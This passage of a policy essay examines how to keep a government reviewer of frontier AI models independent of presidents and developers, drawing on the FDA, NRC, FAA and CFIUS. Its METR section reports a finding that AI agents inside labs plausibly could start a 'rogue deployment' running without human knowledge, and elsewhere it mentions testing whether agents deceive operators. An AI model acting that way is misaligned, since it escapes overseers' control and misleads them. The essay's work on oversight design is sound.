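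The technical staff's position is less certain. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court did not decide whether the president can directly remove officials whom a department head appoints. It adds that the ruling may affect civil service protections. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, found it notable that the Court made no exception for those protections, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A president who could dismiss individual testers could influence a review without going through the head of the agency.

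The Congressional Research Service suggests two voting rules that Congress could use. A quorum rule stops a commission from acting when too few members are present. A supermajority rule could require four votes out of five, so the president's party would need at least one vote from outside the party.

The effect of both rules depends on what happens to a model when the commission cannot act. Suppose the president dismisses two of five members and the law requires four votes. If models can be released unless the commission issues a stop order, the remaining members can't block any of them, which suits a president who wants no oversight. If each new model needs the commission's approval, none can be released, and a president could use that to put pressure on the whole industry. This could happen, since the National Labor Relations Board lacked a quorum for most of 2025 after Trump dismissed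 one of its members.

Congress could also prepare for a court defeat. When the Supreme Court strikes down a removal protection, it usually leaves the rest of the agency intact. An AI commission could then keep its power to block models after losing its independence, and Congress might need a veto-proof majority to take that power back. The original law could avoid this by requiring the commission, if it lost the protection, to get a court's permission before blocking a model.

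### Where could the reviewer sit?

The ratings below are rough judgements. They assume adequate funding, and that the president can dismiss the head of any executive agency.

| Home | Speed | Expertise | Access to secrets | Resistance to pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-member commission | Slow to set up, and members must agree | Must recruit | Depends on clearances | Moderate, through voting rules |
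| Board or centre within NIST | Fast | Broad, through CAISI | Moderate | Weak |
| Senate-confirmed assistant secretary | Fast | Can use CAISI | Good | Weak to moderate |
| NSA | Fast | Strong on hacking, weaker on biology | Excellent | Weak |
| Energy Department | Fairly fast | Strong on weapons and computing | Excellent | Weak at the top, better in the laboratories |
| New department | Years to set up | Must recruit | Good | Weak |
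| Federal judges | Depends on deadlines | None of their own | Good, case by case | Strong |
| UK AISI | Fast | Strong | Good | Weak in law |
| EU AI Office | Moderate | Growing, with a small team | Limited | Strong against national governments, weaker against the Commission |

**Commerce.** NIST, the standards institute within the Commerce Department, is the easiest place to start because it already houses CAISI. But a secretary can redirect an office that has no statute of its own. The department dropped "Safety" from CAISI's name in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have made CAISI harder to abolish but let the secretary choose its director. Amended text for H.R. 9363, published by the House Science Committee (2026), would similarly put a new Center for AI Security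 and Innovation within NIST, overseen by a Commerce under secretary.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act relies on another new official, an under secretary for AI security. According to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office, the Commerce Secretary would appoint this official, who would write the rules and license the private verifiers. *The Frontier Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the bill for creating such an important post in one line of its definitions. Unless a law provides otherwise, whoever appoints an official can usually dismiss them. Senate confirmation would let senators question a nominee in public and reject an unqualified one, but it would not protect the official afterwards.

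The NSA can compare a model's abilities with what it knows about foreign hackers, but it is part of the Defense Department, and its secrecy would make political interference hard to detect. The Energy Department has expertise in nuclear weapons and large computers. Contractors run 16 of its 17 national laboratories, so the president cannot directly dismiss most of their scientists, although the department controls the contracts.

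No single agency has all the necessary expertise. An aide working on Sen. Maria Cantwell's AI safety framework told Roll Call that tests for biological or nuclear weapons might need national security specialists, while outside testers could check whether AI agents deceive their operators (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). A small office could coordinate several testers, which would also make it harder for one official to suppress an unwelcome result. A new department could bring the specialists together, but its head would sit in the president's cabinet, so its higher rank would not make it more independent.

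**Judges.** Roll Call also reports that Cruz wants a role for "independent judges" in AI safety. The phrase could mean federal judges or expert referees. The referees' independence would depend on the terms of their hiring. Federal judges would be the hardest to pressure because they have life tenure and don't need security clearances. But they decide legal disputes and probably could not run a licensing system.

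Judges could review decisions quickly and in secret, as they do on the court that authorises foreign-intelligence surveillance. That court's judges hear classified evidence, and in an emergency the attorney general can begin surveillance first and apply within seven days. Under a similar rule, an official who blocked Heron on 8 March 2027 would have to apply to a judge by 15 March. But the surveillance court usually hears only the government's side, so Alder would need a lawyer with access to the evidence. A specialist court modelled on the US Tax Court might have more technical knowledge, but *Slaughter* left open whether Congress can protect Tax Court judges from dismissal.

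UK AISI is part of a ministry, and the government changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name in 2025 without needing a vote in Parliament. Its testers have some practical protection because ministers do not normally hire or fire individual civil servants. The institute also has no power to block a release, so a minister could gain less by influencing its findings.

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, whose members may not take instructions from national governments. That protects the Office from a government that wants to help a local developer. But the Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, so it could hesitate to restrict an American model during difficult talks. An independent scientific panel can alert the Office to a dangerous model, which makes it harder for the Office to quietly ignore such a model.

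### Should elected leaders decide?

The argument against independence is that voters can punish a president, but not a commissioner, for a bad decision. Roberts wrote that when officials use power badly, people should know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". He also argued that freeing an agency from the president often increases Congress's influence over it. For example, a committee chair who controls an AI commission's budget could press it to help a company in the chair's state.

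The argument is especially strong for national security. A president may know that a foreign army is about to use a similar model, or that hospitals urgently need Heron to repair their software. A commission might never see that intelligence, and its members could spend days negotiating when the government has only hours to act.

Supporters of independence can reply that voters cannot hold a president responsible for decisions they never learn about. Conner, at the Center for American Progress, imagines a president who secretly lets the Republican National Committee use a new model before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. The president could also hold back one company's model and release one from a rival company in which his family had invested. By the next election, the affected companies and voters might still not know the reason for the decision.

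A single leader does not guarantee speed either. EPA has one administrator, yet most of its new-chemical reviews ran late. For emergencies, a law could let one official impose a short stop order and require a commission or court to approve any extension. The president could then act at once on secret intelligence, but could not keep Heron off the market indefinitely without persuading the commission or court.

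### Protections that don't depend on dismissal

Suppose the testers finish on 28 February and find Heron no more dangerous than models already on sale. A White House aide dislikes the model's answers about the president and asks the Commerce Secretary to hold it back. The secretary knows that refusing the aide could mean losing the job.

Written criteria would limit the secretary's choices. If the law allowed a block only for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, Heron's politics would not be a valid reason. Dismissing the secretary would not change that, because a successor would have to apply the same law. Criteria in an agency's rules are easier to change than those in a statute, but changing a rule normally requires public notice and takes months, which is too slow to punish one model.

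The law could also separate the technical findings from the decision. The testers would sign their report, identify the version they examined, and send copies to the secretary, Alder and the relevant committees of Congress at the same time. The secretary could disagree with the report but not edit it. American aviation has a similar division. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and makes recommendations, while the Federal Aviation Administration writes the rules. The Transportation Secretary must respond to the board's recommendations in writing within 90 days.

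If the secretary also had to give written reasons, a court could compare them with the testers' report. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Department's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed it was contrived. Courts rarely go that far and usually defer to the executive on national security. Alder would still have a much better case with a signed report in its favour than with only a suspicion about the aide.

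Court review has gaps that an AI law would need to close. The general statute on challenging agencies does not cover decisions the president makes personally, and the export-control statute exempts most Commerce Department decisions from that general statute. An AI law could name the official who must decide and apply the same court review to every restriction on a frontier model. Conner would require disclosure and access to the courts "regardless of the authority used". That would stop officials from avoiding the rules by switching to export controls, as they could under the FRONTIER Act.

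Reports to Congress could reveal political pressure, especially if the secretary had to disclose any instructions from the White House. Conner also suggests letting Congress override a restriction, but the president could veto the override. In 2019 Congress voted to end Trump's emergency declaration at the Mexican border, and Trump vetoed the resolution. A restriction that expired after 90 days unless Congress renewed it would avoid this problem, but a divided Congress might let a justified restriction lapse.

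### If the president wants the model released

These protections mostly help a developer whose model the government wants to block. Suppose the testers find Heron dangerous, but the president wants it released because Alder is a political ally. Alder would have no reason to sue. Other people would struggle to sue because federal courts require a specific injury that has happened or is about to happen. A general fear of cyberattacks would probably not be enough.

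Congress could forbid release unless the testers agreed, but that would give them power over Alder, and they would probably lose any protection they had as investigators. A more modest rule would let the secretary overrule the testers but delay the release until seven days after Congress received the testers' report and the secretary's reasons. Heron's launch would move from 8 to 15 March. Members could use that week to question the secretary, in a closed session if necessary, but they would need a new law to stop the release.

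## How can a reviewer stay independent of the developers?

A testing body that no president can pressure may still depend on the company whose model it tests. A short review increases that dependence, because using the developer's resources is the quickest way to save time.

Suppose the reviewer has 30 days with Heron. It might need a week to build its own software for running the model as an agent, while Alder's software works on the first morning. Alder also has computers already running Heron, hundreds of test results, and engineers who can explain a strange result within the hour. Using any one of these is reasonable, but a reviewer that uses all of them will mostly learn what Alder already knew, from people who want the launch to go ahead. METR relied heavily on Anthropic's information in this way when it assessed Mythos 5.1.

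### Fees at the FDA and the NRC

Companies pay the FDA more than $4 million to review a typical new drug, and such fees cover roughly two-thirds of what the agency spends on human drugs. The FDA used the money to hire more staff, which made reviews faster. In a 2003 study, Carpenter and three colleagues found that review times depended on the number of reviewers, and that it made little difference whether fees or taxes paid for them.

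There is little evidence that the fees changed the FDA's decisions. GAO found that about 3.1 percent of new drugs approved in the years before the 1992 fee law were later withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with about 3.5 percent in the years after it. With so few withdrawals, that difference could easily be due to chance. The studies of drug-review deadlines found more worrying signs, but those concern the deadlines that came with the fees rather than the fees themselves.

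The design of the fees may explain why they have done little visible harm. A company pays whether the FDA approves or refuses its drug, and a legal formula sets the agency's total fee income, so one more approval does not enlarge the budget. The NRC must likewise recover nearly all its budget from the industry. Hourly charges bring in part of it and annual fees make up the rest, so a longer review mainly changes which company pays. That weakens the complaint in Trump's nuclear order that hourly billing rewards delay.

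Industry has more influence when the fees come up for renewal. The FDA's authority to collect them expires every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates its performance goals with the companies. Because the agency would have to lay off reviewers if the talks failed, it is in a weak position to ask for slower reviews.

Far fewer companies would fund a reviewer of frontier AI. If six developers split a $300 million budget equally and one left, the reviewer would lose $50 million, a sixth of its income. A law could reduce that risk by fixing the total, dividing any shortfall among the remaining companies and letting the reviewer keep a reserve.

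### Staff who come from the laboratories and go back

Ordinary US civil service pay is capped a little below $200,000 a year. Frontier developers often pay experienced researchers several times as much, partly in shares. A government tester can therefore expect a large raise by joining a company whose models they have tested.

People already move in both directions between AI developers and the government bodies that test their models. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before moving to UK AISI, and Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of what is now CAISI, joined Anthropic in 2025. Neither move suggests misconduct, and UK AISI could hardly have learned to test frontier models without people who had built them.

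Research on other agencies is mixed on whether reviewers favor firms that might hire them. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that patent examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them, and were also lenient towards other likely employers. But a 2015 study by Ed deHaan and others found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later left to defend companies were, if anything, tougher in office than their colleagues. Lawyers can show their skill by winning hard cases, while examiners gain little by refusing patents. AI testers may be closer to the lawyers, since finding a serious flaw in Heron would impress most laboratories, though then arguing for a delay to the launch might impress them less.

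Friendships with developers' staff can threaten a reviewer's independence as much as job prospects can. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside. The objection is fair, although METR has published findings unfavourable to the companies it studied. Its *Progress Report* (2026) examined the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and concluded that agents inside such companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge. This shows that METR can report bad news, but an outsider cannot tell what an evaluator with weaker ties would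 have added.

Warner's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (S. 5061, U.S. Senate, 2026) would reserve places on a government AI Risk Board for leading technical experts affiliated with developers and for unaffiliated ones, with no limit on the number of either. Members would have to publicly disclose relevant jobs and investments. They could not take part in decisions from which they or their employers would "directly and materially benefit", and the board would remove anyone who broke its conflict-of-interest policy.

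The word "directly" leaves a loophole. The board's work would affect which models the NSA sees before release. If an Alder scientist voted for a hacking threshold just above Heron's score, Alder could say that the threshold applied to every company and benefited Alder only indirectly. Letting affiliated experts advise but not vote would close this loophole and keep most of their knowledge.

### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

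The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees certify parts of their own aircraft on its behalf, because it has too few engineers to check everything and the manufacturers' engineers know the designs best. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees did this work, and an FAA office with fewer than 50 staff supervised them.

Boeing's 737 MAX included software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Faulty readings triggered it before two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had at first delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and that by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

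House investigators described how information failed to reach the regulator. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew of the test, but the investigators found no sign that anyone had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of employees with this authority said they had perceived undue pressure.

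A federal advisory committee set up after the crashes concluded in January 2020 that the FAA had followed its process and that doing all the work itself, rather than delegating some of it, would not necessarily have produced a safer aircraft. Later that year, Congress passed a reform law that kept delegation but required the FAA to approve each new company employee who would act for it, give each one an FAA adviser and let them contact the agency directly. Managers who interfere with these employees can be fined. The FAA must also review the safety assumptions behind a new critical system before delegating decisions about it.

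These changes only partly solved the problem. An expert panel created by the same law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and layoff rankings.

A reviewer of Heron could use the same division of work. Alder's staff might run the standard benchmarks while the reviewer repeated a random sample, because errors in those tests would be easy to catch. The reviewer should run any tests of a new ability. The FAA's experience also suggests that the reviewer should find out early whether Alder has changed Heron since describing it, as Boeing did when it made MCAS more powerful during development.

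### Who sets the terms of access?

An evaluator that needs a developer's permission may accept a contract that limits which version it tests, how many questions it can ask, or what it can publish. It also has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, since it will want access to the next model too. METR initially relied on developers' permission. *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role* described its early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots, for which the companies supplied some non-public access and computing credits. METR thought evaluators needed formal arrangements and access commitments instead.

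Anthropic has started to give METR staff access like an employee's under its newest arrangement, which *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

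Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison leaves out that these examiners work for the government and can legally demand records, while METR is present by invitation. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. By Anthropic's own standard, independent evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. Six people working on Anthropic's laptops in its offices depend on it operationally to some extent, even if they could publish a protest the day it locked them out.

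Some restrictions are justified by security. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key to public models in the first and probed METR's systems in the second. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a developer handing over an unreleased model would want protection against further attacks.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a very large developer's security rules for its verifier to be reasonable and "narrowly tailored", and the verifier's report to describe any material limit on the verifier's access. By contrast, S. 5061 would let the NSA restrict what outside researchers publish about models in its test-bed, to protect classified or "proprietary" information. Because the bill does not define "proprietary", Alder might argue that the word covers an embarrassing test result, and the researcher would have little basis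 for disagreeing.

### Choosing the evaluator

Even an evaluator with full access may be lenient with a developer that can replace it. The designs below differ mainly in how much they limit the developer's choice of evaluator.

| Method | Who chooses | Who pays | Main weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired by the developer | Developer | Developer | The developer can replace a strict evaluator | September accord; Anthropic's draft |
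| Licensed by government | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer | Licensed evaluators still compete for clients | FRONTIER Act, July text |
| Assigned by government | Government | Developer, at a fixed rate | Officials can pick a favourite | None of the US bills discussed here |
| Paid from a common fund | Government or the fund's board | All developers | Whoever runs the fund controls the work | Indian pollution-audit trial |

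Anthropic's draft is in the first row, with a few safeguards. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and a laboratory could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that evaluators could certify themselves and that Commerce could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicts that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price.

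The rule on payment does not stop a developer from dropping an evaluator over a damning report. If an evaluator has three clients that each pay $20 million a year, one of them can pay in full for such a report and then hire someone else, costing the evaluator a third of its income. The draft is also weaker than the framework Anthropic published in June, in which Amodei wanted governments and industry to set standards for evaluators and make sure they had funding and access. A company spokesperson nevertheless said the draft represented the framework's proposals.

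Massachusetts is considering a bill that would also require developers to hire independent evaluators. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that the evaluators would assess models for catastrophic risks every four months. More frequent audits would keep the findings current, but the evaluator would also lose more fees if the developer replaced it.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan proposed to revise in November, belongs in the second row. To get a licence, a verifier would have to prove its independence from the AI industry. It would also have to report its funding sources and check its staff for conflicts of interest. It would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so Alder could not ask for a softer draft before officials saw the findings. It would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out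 to be inadequately protected, unless it had warned of the weakness and the developer had failed to fix it.

That last rule gives a verifier a reason to be strict, although the Act partly offsets it by protecting verifiers from most lawsuits over a catastrophe. The Act bars payments tied to results for the separate yearly audits of whether large developers follow their own safety frameworks, but it leaves verifiers' conflicts of interest to later regulations. GAO would report every year on how independent the verifiers were.

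Licensing shifts some of a verifier's dependence from developers to the government. A president could use the licensing official in the Commerce Department to force out a verifier that had offended the White House. Self-certification avoids this risk, which may be part of its appeal to a company that lost two models because of an export letter. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies accept the risk and are asking Congress for mandatory, independent audits and standards set by the government.

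The best evidence for the last two rows comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo and three colleagues ran a trial with 473 plants. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors for accuracy. The auditors in this group were 80 percent less likely than the others to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants they audited cut their emissions.

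The trial tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much of the gain came from random assignment. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than a model's danger. Gujarat had many auditors, while an AI regulator might find only two or three organisations able to test Heron for biological risks. A common fund would still help there, because a strict evaluator could keep its income even if it were the only one officials could choose.

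### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Evaluators depend on a developer's employees as well as its contracts. In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised the question of what those employees can safely tell evaluators.

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers. They had allegedly passed confidential material to an outside safety group, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). A week later, in an open letter to the company's safety bodies, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, the three researchers, denied mishandling sensitive information.

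ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported both accounts of the dismissals. OpenAI said its investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out, and gave no further details.

Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him for how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face hack. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored and, according to the letter, had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The letter also warned that the way OpenAI handled the dismissals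 had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the policies and the messages. A company may have to dismiss someone who leaks secrets, even to a respected evaluator. But if staff don't know which conversations are allowed, the cautious ones will say less, and an evaluator with only a few weeks cannot easily learn what they left out. At Boeing, too, the people who knew about the simulator test worked for the manufacturer.

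The FRONTIER Act would entitle verifiers to timely access to a developer's personnel, but that right alone would leave engineers unsure whether they could be fired for answering honestly. To settle this before a dispute arises, Alder could publish a list of what its staff must withhold, such as customer data, and the law could protect any other answer they gave to an authorised evaluator.

### The cost of complete separation

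A reviewer that refused to accept developers' money, hire their former employees, or use their test results and help would be very independent but probably not very good at reviewing. Its staff might spend days finding a fault in their setup that an Alder engineer would have recognised at once. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, made a related point about METR's new arrangement, saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)).

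Partial remedies can keep most of the expertise. US aviation law stops a manufacturer from using a former FAA inspector or engineer as its representative before the agency for two years after that person oversaw the company, but the former official can still take a job there. A similar rule would let a tester join Alder but keep them away from Alder's submissions. It would be less likely to put off recruits than a ban on taking the job. Reviewers hired from Alder need a rule too, which could require them to sell any Alder shares and spend their first year on other companies' models.

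Guaranteed access would remove the evaluator's fear of losing access to the next model. A law could require Alder to give the evaluator access to Heron, and to Alder's records and staff, by a fixed date. It could also extend the review by a day for each day Alder was late, and forbid Alder to withdraw access after an unfavourable report.

If the reviewer tested Heron on its own computers, Alder could not see which tests it chose and so could not train Heron to pass them. The computers would be expensive, and a second copy of the weights would give thieves a second target. The Energy Department's laboratories are a plausible host because they already protect weapons secrets on some of the world's largest computers. A reviewer without that option could work on Alder's machines with the logging switched off, which the European Commission can already require.

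## What should be heard, explained and published?

Rules on dismissal, fees and access make a reviewer harder to influence, but outsiders can't tell whether those rules work unless they can see some of the review. A law can require the reviewer to hear outsiders before deciding, to give written reasons, or to publish its evidence.

| Duty | Help with accuracy | Help with independence | Time before the decision |
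|---|---|---|---|
| Hear outsiders | Someone may know of a fault the staff missed | The company is not the only voice the reviewer hears | About three to seven months for the NRC's old mandatory hearings, and a year or more for some contested ones |
| Give written reasons | Explaining a conclusion exposes gaps in it | A court or Congress can compare the reasons with the law | Three weeks in one NRC plan |
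| Publish the evidence | Outside experts can find errors | Officials can't quietly drop an unwelcome result | None, if publication follows the decision |

### The NRC's mandatory hearings

In 1957 Congress required a hearing on every application to build a commercial reactor, even if nobody objected. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's predecessor both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress thought its licensing lacked transparency. The statute requires 30 days' notice but leaves the hearing's format to the agency.

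For decades the NRC used this hearing to check its own staff's work. Once the staff had finished their review, the commissioners or a licensing board questioned them and the applicant about whether it was adequate. The public could read the documents but not take part. Burdick, Wagner and Gehin (2025), in *Recommendations to Improve Nuclear Licensing*, found that hearings held between 2009 and 2023 took four to seven months, most often six. None reached a different conclusion from the staff's. Because the hearing could not begin until the review was complete, all of that time delayed the licence.

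In *Revisiting the Mandatory Hearing Process at the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Clark, 2024), the NRC's general counsel proposed a faster hearing that would use only written evidence. It would take about eight weeks, including three for the commissioners to decide after the last answers arrived. Shorter decisions would save some of the time, since earlier ones had consisted mostly of summaries of the evidence. The NRC used a written hearing for Hermes 2, a test reactor, and issued the permit 83 days after the staff's final review document. At nearly 12 weeks, this took longer than the proposed eight but was about half the usual delay.

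The NRC changed the process again after the ADVANCE Act set dates for finishing some hearings and Trump ordered the agency in 2025 to streamline them. The NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) removed the requirement that the hearing produce environmental findings. In June, the *Policy Statement on Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (Federal Register, 2026) moved the hearing to about 30 days after docketing. NRC staff now run it near the proposed site. The public gets up to three hours for questions and comments, with five minutes per speaker at a time, and can submit them in writing for two more weeks.

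Local residents can now tell the staff about a flood risk that the application overlooked, but they can't comment on the safety evaluation because the staff have not yet written it. The commissioners no longer hold a formal hearing to check the finished work. The NRC adopted the policy without asking for public comment, reasoning that the public could participate in each hearing.

### Should uncontested hearings go?

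A bill in Congress would end the requirement to hold hearings that nobody has requested, according to Exchange Monitor (2026). Former NRC commissioners support the idea, the American Nuclear Society reports in *Former NRC commissioners lend support to efforts to eliminate mandatory hearings* (2025). Breakthrough Institute's *Rethinking Uncontested Mandatory Hearings at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* cites an NRC estimate of 1,500 staff hours to prepare for the hearing on Hermes 1, an earlier test reactor, compared with 18,000 for the whole review.

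Supporters of the bill also argue that the original reason for the hearings no longer applies. Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, so a different department now promotes nuclear power. The NRC publishes its documents online, and anyone with a direct interest can still ask for a contested hearing.

The hearings never changed the staff's conclusion, which is the best evidence for abolishing them, but this may understate their value. Clark's plan allowed the commissioners to add a licence condition or ask for missing documentation, and neither would count as a different conclusion. Engineers may also work more carefully if they expect questions. And since 2024 Congress has told the NRC not to limit the benefits of nuclear energy unnecessarily, which revives some of the 1957 concern about an agency with two aims. Burdick and colleagues work for a laboratory that hosts reactor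 projects, so they have an interest in faster licensing. Even so, six months is a long delay for a check with so little visible effect. A short written check would preserve much of the benefit.

### Contested hearings and outside experts

A contested hearing is a stricter test, because an opponent can bring its own experts and challenge the evidence on a particular issue. Burdick and colleagues estimate that such a hearing can take a year or more after the staff finish the relevant part of their review. In one case, over a site at Clinch River, Tennessee, the first file alone listed 432 documents.

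The NRC proposed in 2026 to shorten most evidentiary hearings to four or five months, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC shares details on proposed rules to streamline hearing timelines*. Under the proposal, a challenge filed after the initial deadline would not delay the licensing decision. The NRC adopted the final rule in October.

The independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards gives the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a relatively quick second opinion. *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing* (Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve, 2026) found that the committee's reviews had taken up about 3 to 11 percent of total licensing time. In 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to cut the committee's work to the minimum required by law and focus it on issues that are "unique, novel and noteworthy", according to the NRC.

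Bowen and colleagues agree that the committee could skip some familiar designs, but they want the committee to choose which ones. If the agency or the White House chose, it could keep an awkward case away from the experts.

The NRC also publishes its staff's safety evaluations, so Lyman could point to the questions he thought the staff had left open in the TerraPower review. Outsiders have no comparable document for the government's review of GPT-5.6.

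### Votes and refusal letters at the FDA

The FDA can ask a committee of outside experts to discuss a drug in public and vote on it, but the agency does not have to follow the vote. Ross Daval and colleagues studied votes from 2010 to 2021 and found that the FDA approved 97 percent of the drugs that committees favoured and turned down 67 percent of those they opposed. This does not prove that the votes influenced the agency, since the committees and the agency saw much the same data.

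The value of a public vote is clearest when the agency disagrees with it. In November 2020, no member of an FDA advisory committee voted that the main evidence showed the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm was effective. The FDA approved the drug seven months later, and three committee members resigned. The committee could not stop the approval, but because it had voted publicly, the public could see that the agency had overruled its advisers.

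Until recently the FDA usually kept its refusal letters secret, so the public relied on what companies chose to reveal. In a 2015 paper in the *BMJ*, FDA staff compared 61 letters with the companies' announcements. In seven of the letters, the FDA reported higher death rates among patients taking the drug, and only one company announcement mentioned this. In July 2025 the agency released more than 200 old letters, and in September it promised to publish new ones promptly, with trade secrets removed.

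Published refusals also help other applicants. The Hangzhou company that had to guess why its chatbot failed China's review might have saved months by reading why others had failed. But a refusal letter comes too late to correct the decision it explains, so it can't replace an expert meeting held before the decision.

### Near-total secrecy at CFIUS

CFIUS, which reviews foreign investments, holds no public hearings and normally will not even confirm that it is examining a deal. Federal law exempts companies' filings from freedom-of-information requests. This confidentiality encourages companies to hand over sensitive material, and the absence of hearings leaves more of the short review period for analysis. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether CFIUS treats similar buyers alike.

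Despite its secrecy, CFIUS briefs Congress and publishes yearly statistics, and the courts require that the companies involved get some explanation. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, to sell wind-farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. An appeals court ruled in 2014 that Ralls should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to answer it. A reviewer could give Alder the same right without holding a public hearing or revealing classified sources.

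### Five questions about the White House framework

The White House has disclosed less about its AI framework than CFIUS discloses about its own process. The framework's text is unpublished although it is not classified, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the records. The government released 132 pages in September, but they revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the group.

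De Mooy proposed judging the framework by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions. The table compares what outsiders know with what De Mooy wants them to know.

| Question | What outsiders know | What De Mooy wants |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | Closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, neither clearly defined | Public categories of capability and a standard of evidence |
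| How long can the review last, and what happens then? | Up to 30 days, with no known default | A maximum period, then release unless the government invokes a legal power and explains why |
| Who gets early access? | About 100 organisations in August, chosen by unpublished criteria | Published criteria |
| How can a developer challenge a decision? | No known appeal | A written explanation, a way to get the restriction lifted, and an appeal to another authority |
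| What will the public learn, and when? | No published commitment | Yearly statistics, and prompt notice of any restriction |

De Mooy would limit the reviewer to a fixed list of outcomes, such as release with conditions or a delay of stated length, and require written reasons for each. This would have given OpenAI something to contest during its 13-day wait.

De Mooy also wants consequences for a reviewer that fails to report. The failure would first be referred to an inspector general or Congress, and repeated failures could end the programme unless Congress renewed it. Without some penalty, an overloaded agency would probably fall behind on its reports before its reviews.

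### Sorting the material from an AI review

The public does not need to see everything a reviewer learns about Heron. A law could sort the material into three groups before the first review, so that officials would not have to argue about each page under deadline.

| Group | Examples | When others could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Criteria, dates, version reviewed, decision, summary reasons, list of tests skipped | Criteria before the review, the rest on decision day |
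| Cleared reviewers and Congress | Dangerous test results, unrepaired weaknesses, secret test questions | Weaknesses after repair, questions once the reviewer stops using them |
| Trade secrets, for the reviewer only | Weights, training methods, unannounced products | Product plans at launch, the rest only if Alder agrees |

A single finding can include information for all three groups. Suppose Heron takes control of a simulated power station in four of ten attempts. The public could learn that Heron exceeded the hacking limit and must wait for repairs. Congressional committees could see the success rate and the type of equipment. Only the reviewer would see the training methods that Alder thinks explain the result.

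Alder might claim that the failed test was a trade secret. The law should rule out that claim in advance, because trade-secret protection exists to keep rivals from copying valuable methods, not to hide a product's dangers from its users.

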